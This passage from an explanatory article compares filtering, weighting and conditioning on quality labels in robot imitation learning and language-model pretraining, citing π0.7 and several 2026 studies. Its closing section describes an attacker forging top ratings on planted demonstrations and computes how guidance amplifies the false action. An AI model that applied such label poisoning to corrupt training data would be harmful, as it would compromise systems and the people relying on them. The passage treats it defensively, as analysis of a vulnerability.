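In the poor demonstrations, careless operators move too fast on average, so averaging doesn't remove their error as it would for the cheap thermometer, whose readings were right on average. The model also needs the quality label, because it can't infer from the observation whether the operator was careful, whereas a large model can recognise junk web pages by their appearance.

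### Filtering, weighting and conditioning

All three methods use the same labels. Filtering trains only on the good demonstrations. Weighting trains on all of them but multiplies each one's loss by a weight. Conditioning gives every demonstration full weight and supplies the label as an input.

The table applies them to the wine glass. Its last column gives the effective sample size, which takes no account of bias.

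| Method | Gripper moves slowly | Effective number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 41% | 100 |
| Good demonstrations count four times as much | 64% | 66 |
| Good demonstrations only | 90% | 30 |
| Conditioning, good quality requested | 90% | 30 to about 98 |

How much conditioning on quality helps depends on how much good and poor demonstrations have in common. Suppose a robot must learn the right speed in 100 different situations, with 30 good and 70 poor demonstrations of each, and speeds within each group have standard deviation σ. If careless operators are too fast by the same amount everywhere, the model can estimate that amount from all 10,000 demonstrations and subtract it from the poor ones. Each situation then has the equivalent of 98 good demonstrations instead of 30. But if the gap in one situation differs from the average gap by more than about 0.22σ, filtering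 out the poor demonstrations gives a better estimate there. If the gaps have nothing in common, the model learns no more about good actions from conditioning than from filtering.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites research on RoboMimic, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which filtering out the worst demonstrations significantly improved the trained policy.

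Confidence-weighted imitation, an older alternative, weights each demonstration by the estimated probability that it is optimal. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) had these confidence scores for only some of the demonstrations, so they trained a classifier to predict the rest. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) found with data from a tutoring system that adding weaker demonstrations made the learned policy worse when the method ignored their quality, and better when it ranked them.

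Weighting is a compromise, as the table shows. With any positive weight on poor demonstrations, the robot learns some careless behaviour, and unequal weights reduce the effective number of samples.

### Tags in language-model training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had earlier used quality labels to train language models in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They automatically scored training text for toxicity, personal information or poor code style, and put a good or bad marker before each passage. When using the trained model, they requested good text with the good marker. This reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary training, and largely preserved the model's other abilities. Labelling balanced these two aims best among the five methods they tested, which included filtering and weighting.

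*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method from 2022 called Quark. Quark repeatedly requests text with the highest label from a model, scores and relabels the results, and retrains the model on them.

A tag can also name the source of a text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on artificial biographies mixed with junk. When seven eighths of the tokens were junk, a model could store about twenty times less useful knowledge from the same exposure to the useful text. Marking the useful text with a source tag recovered much of the loss, although the tag didn't indicate that the source was reliable. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real web text by adding each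 page's web address. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way needed a third less text to match ordinary training.

### The π0.7 experiment

π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, applies the same idea to robots. It is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into motor commands, and has about five billion parameters. Its training data include failed demonstrations and recordings of earlier models at work. The company's announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), acknowledges that such recordings would ordinarily risk teaching the model worse actions.

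Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, the technical paper, describe three labels, which they call metadata:

- speed, given as the length of the episode in intervals of 500 time steps
- quality, a score from 1 to 5 that people assign to the whole episode
- mistake, a true-or-false label that people assign to each segment

The labels appear as text in the model's instructions. When the robot is in use, the instructions always specify quality 5, no mistakes, and a duration shorter than that of about 85% of the recorded episodes for that task.

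Training leaves out all the labels in 15% of examples, so the same network learns both p(a | o) and p(a | o, q). The user can then exaggerate the difference between them, a technique called classifier-free guidance. With a guidance strength of β, the robot samples roughly in proportion to

p(a | o, q) × [p(a | o, q) / p(a | o)]^β.

Ai and colleagues used values of β between 1.3 and 2.2. In the wine-glass example, β = 1.3 would raise the probability of a slow approach from 90% to 99.6%.

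The researchers used a laundry task to test whether labels make weaker data useful. The robot takes a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, folds it and stacks it on other laundry. An attempt succeeds if the fold and the stacking are both right, and the paper's main measures for this task are the success rate and successes per hour. The researchers rated the human demonstrations by speed and fold quality, then made four training sets from the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and all of the data. They trained two models from scratch on each set, one with metadata and one without.

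Without metadata, performance could get worse as the training set grew, but with metadata it kept improving, even though each larger set had a lower average quality. The weakest fifth of the demonstrations, which a filter would discard first, therefore still helped when the metadata indicated their quality.

The user could also request fast folding through the metadata, which may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of model. It doesn't explain why the models with metadata improved as weaker data were added, since all four of them could receive the same request. The results are good evidence that labels reduce waste, but they come from one task with one model for each combination, so chance may account for some of the differences.

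Another comparison covered making espresso, building boxes and two laundry tasks. On all four, the full model did better than both a version without metadata and a version without the recordings of earlier models. The gap was largest in successes per hour. However, the recordings included attempts by specialist models trained with reinforcement learning, so some of that data was very good.

### Matched tests on other models

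In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the three methods on three robot models, using the same 5,000 simulated demonstrations by human operators. A program scored each demonstration by the share of time steps in which the robot made progress, and divided the scores into five equal groups. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 354 demonstrations of 24 new tasks and tested it in 1,200 attempts.

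The table gives success rates from one training run per model. The researchers fine-tuned the conditioned models with the label 5 on every demonstration, so the last column shows the effect of that constant label on a model trained without real quality labels.

| Model | Plain imitation | Conditioned on quality | Plain imitation, then constant label |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
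| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 27.5% |

Conditioning on the quality label beat plain imitation for all three models, but the gain for π0.5 could easily be due to chance. Most of X-VLA's gain also appeared when the label carried no information about quality. Only SmolVLA improved substantially, and it started from a very low level. When Yan and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds per model, conditioning won six of the nine comparisons, tied one and lost two.

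No method was best throughout. For X-VLA, keeping only the best half of the data beat conditioning in all four versions of the comparison. For π0.5, weighting did about as well as conditioning. On a real robot arm, plain imitation succeeded in 76 of 240 attempts and conditioning in 78.

These results are much weaker than those for π0.7. The automatic scores may contain less information than human ratings, or fine-tuning on new tasks may erase part of what the model learned from the labels. The π0.7 experiment tested a task from the training data without any fine-tuning.

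Kang and colleagues report larger gains with π0.5 on two real tasks, carrying wine glasses on a tray and picking cans off a conveyor belt. They divided successful demonstrations into four quality groups and asked the model for top-group behaviour when running the robot. In each round, they added the robot's own successful attempts to the data, recomputed the labels and retrained the model. On the conveyor task, the robot reached 13.0 cans a minute, compared with 8.2 for plain imitation. When the model was trained on only the best 20% of the growing dataset, the rate fell from 8.3 to 6.3 over the same rounds. On the tray task, the success rate rose from 30.7% to 42.0%, while the filtered version improved at first and then got worse.

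The filter is a fairer comparison than the plain model, which never received the extra attempts. Kang and colleagues attribute the filter's decline to lost coverage, because the discarded attempts also showed how to complete the task from different positions. The tray task started with only 50 successful demonstrations, so a filter that keeps 20% leaves ten.

### How finely to label

More precise quality labels leave fewer demonstrations with each label. Kang and colleagues varied the number of quality groups on a simulated task in which the robot fits a square nut onto a peg. They measured quality by speed.

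| Quality groups | Success rate | Steps per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.3% | 139 |
| 8 | 63.2% | 120 |
| 16 | 57.7% | 116 |
| 32 | 28.1% | 112 |

With 32 groups, only about 3% of the data carry the label the user requests. The other 97% still help, but evidently not enough, so a very demanding request has a similar drawback to a very strict filter.

Quality also varies within a demonstration. An operator may hesitate at first and then place the object perfectly, so a single label for the whole episode is wrong about one part or the other. Even so, labelling shorter segments did worse in Kang and colleagues' test. On the nut task, the policy succeeded in 84.3% of attempts with one label per demonstration and 48.0% with a label for each step based on the surrounding movement, though the comparison used a single random seed. They suggest that a local score reflects the stage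 of the task as well as the operator's skill, because even an expert slows down to insert a part. If so, asking the policy for speed throughout the task is wrong during the delicate steps.

Yan and colleagues also found that, on average, conditioning worked better with labels for whole episodes and filtering worked better with labels for short stretches, though both results reversed for π0.5 when they averaged over three seeds. A filter with local labels can cut out the hesitation and keep the good placement. Islam applies weighting locally by spreading each demonstration's rank over its individual decisions, which worked better than weighting whole demonstrations in clinical and tutoring data. The mistake labels in π0.7 are also local, but they are assigned by people, who can tell a necessary pause from a hesitation.

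### Failures with a label

In theory, a correct label makes even failed attempts harmless, because the model can learn p(a | o, failure) separately from p(a | o, success). In practice, both predictions share parameters, so learning one can interfere with the other.

In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a robot model that used failed attempts to steer the robot away from similar actions. The first had a single action generator and was trained with the word "success" or "failure" in front of each instruction. The second had one action generator for successful attempts and another for failed ones, which shared only the part of the model that processes images and language. On average over five simulated tasks, the first version succeeded in 66% of attempts and the second in 80%.

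With its failure generator switched off, the two-generator model beat the single generator by 1 to 5 percentage points on the three tasks for which Zheng and colleagues report this comparison. Labelling failed attempts in the instructions therefore didn't fully protect the single generator from them. Kang and colleagues also found that adding failures as low-quality data made performance worse. π0.7 did benefit from a data mixture that included failures, possibly because the model and its dataset are much larger, but Ai and colleagues didn't test the effect of failures separately.

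### Wrong and forged labels

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that a human expert must watch many demonstrations to grade them. Automatic scoring takes less effort but is less accurate. Yan and colleagues tested their two automatic scores on 50 demonstrations and found rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.53 with human judgement. They warn that scores based on progress may undervalue necessary preparation and recovery from errors.

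Even moderate label errors can undo much of the benefit. If one label in five is wrong in the wine-glass example, the demonstrations labelled good include 24 good ones and 14 poor ones. When asked for good quality, the robot then approaches slowly only 64% of the time, and it gets all five moments right in 11% of attempts instead of 59%.

Another problem with labelling by outcome is that careless attempts sometimes succeed by luck. If slow approaches succeed 90% of the time and fast ones 50%, fast approaches could still make up 44% of the successful attempts, and a robot asked for success would use a fast approach that often.

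*Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses a learned critic to rate short sequences of actions by their expected success. When the rating is uncertain, the model trains on the sequence without a quality label. This avoids some wrong labels while keeping the data. However, the method labels every human demonstration as good, so it does not protect against careless or dishonest demonstrators.

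An attacker who can forge labels will choose the label that users request. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 honest demonstrations, a fifth of them rated 5, and an attacker adds 100 false ones also rated 5. The false demonstrations make up about 1% of the whole dataset but 4.8% of the demonstrations rated 5. A filter that keeps only demonstrations with the top rating has the same weakness.

Guidance can make this worse. If the honest demonstrations at some moment look the same whatever their rating, only the false action distinguishes quality 5 from the rest. By the formula above, guidance with β = 1.3 would then raise the probability of the false action from 4.8% to 29%.

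None of these robot studies gives a worst-case guarantee. Unlike Huber's estimator and the spectral filter, conditioning on a label does not limit the effect of corrupted samples, so a corrupted demonstration with a high rating has as much influence as an uncorrupted one. A developer who accepts demonstrations from strangers would need to check the ratings independently, for example by having trusted people grade a random sample of the top-rated demonstrations. This would help estimate how common false ratings are, but it could easily miss a few dozen demonstrations aimed at one rare situation.
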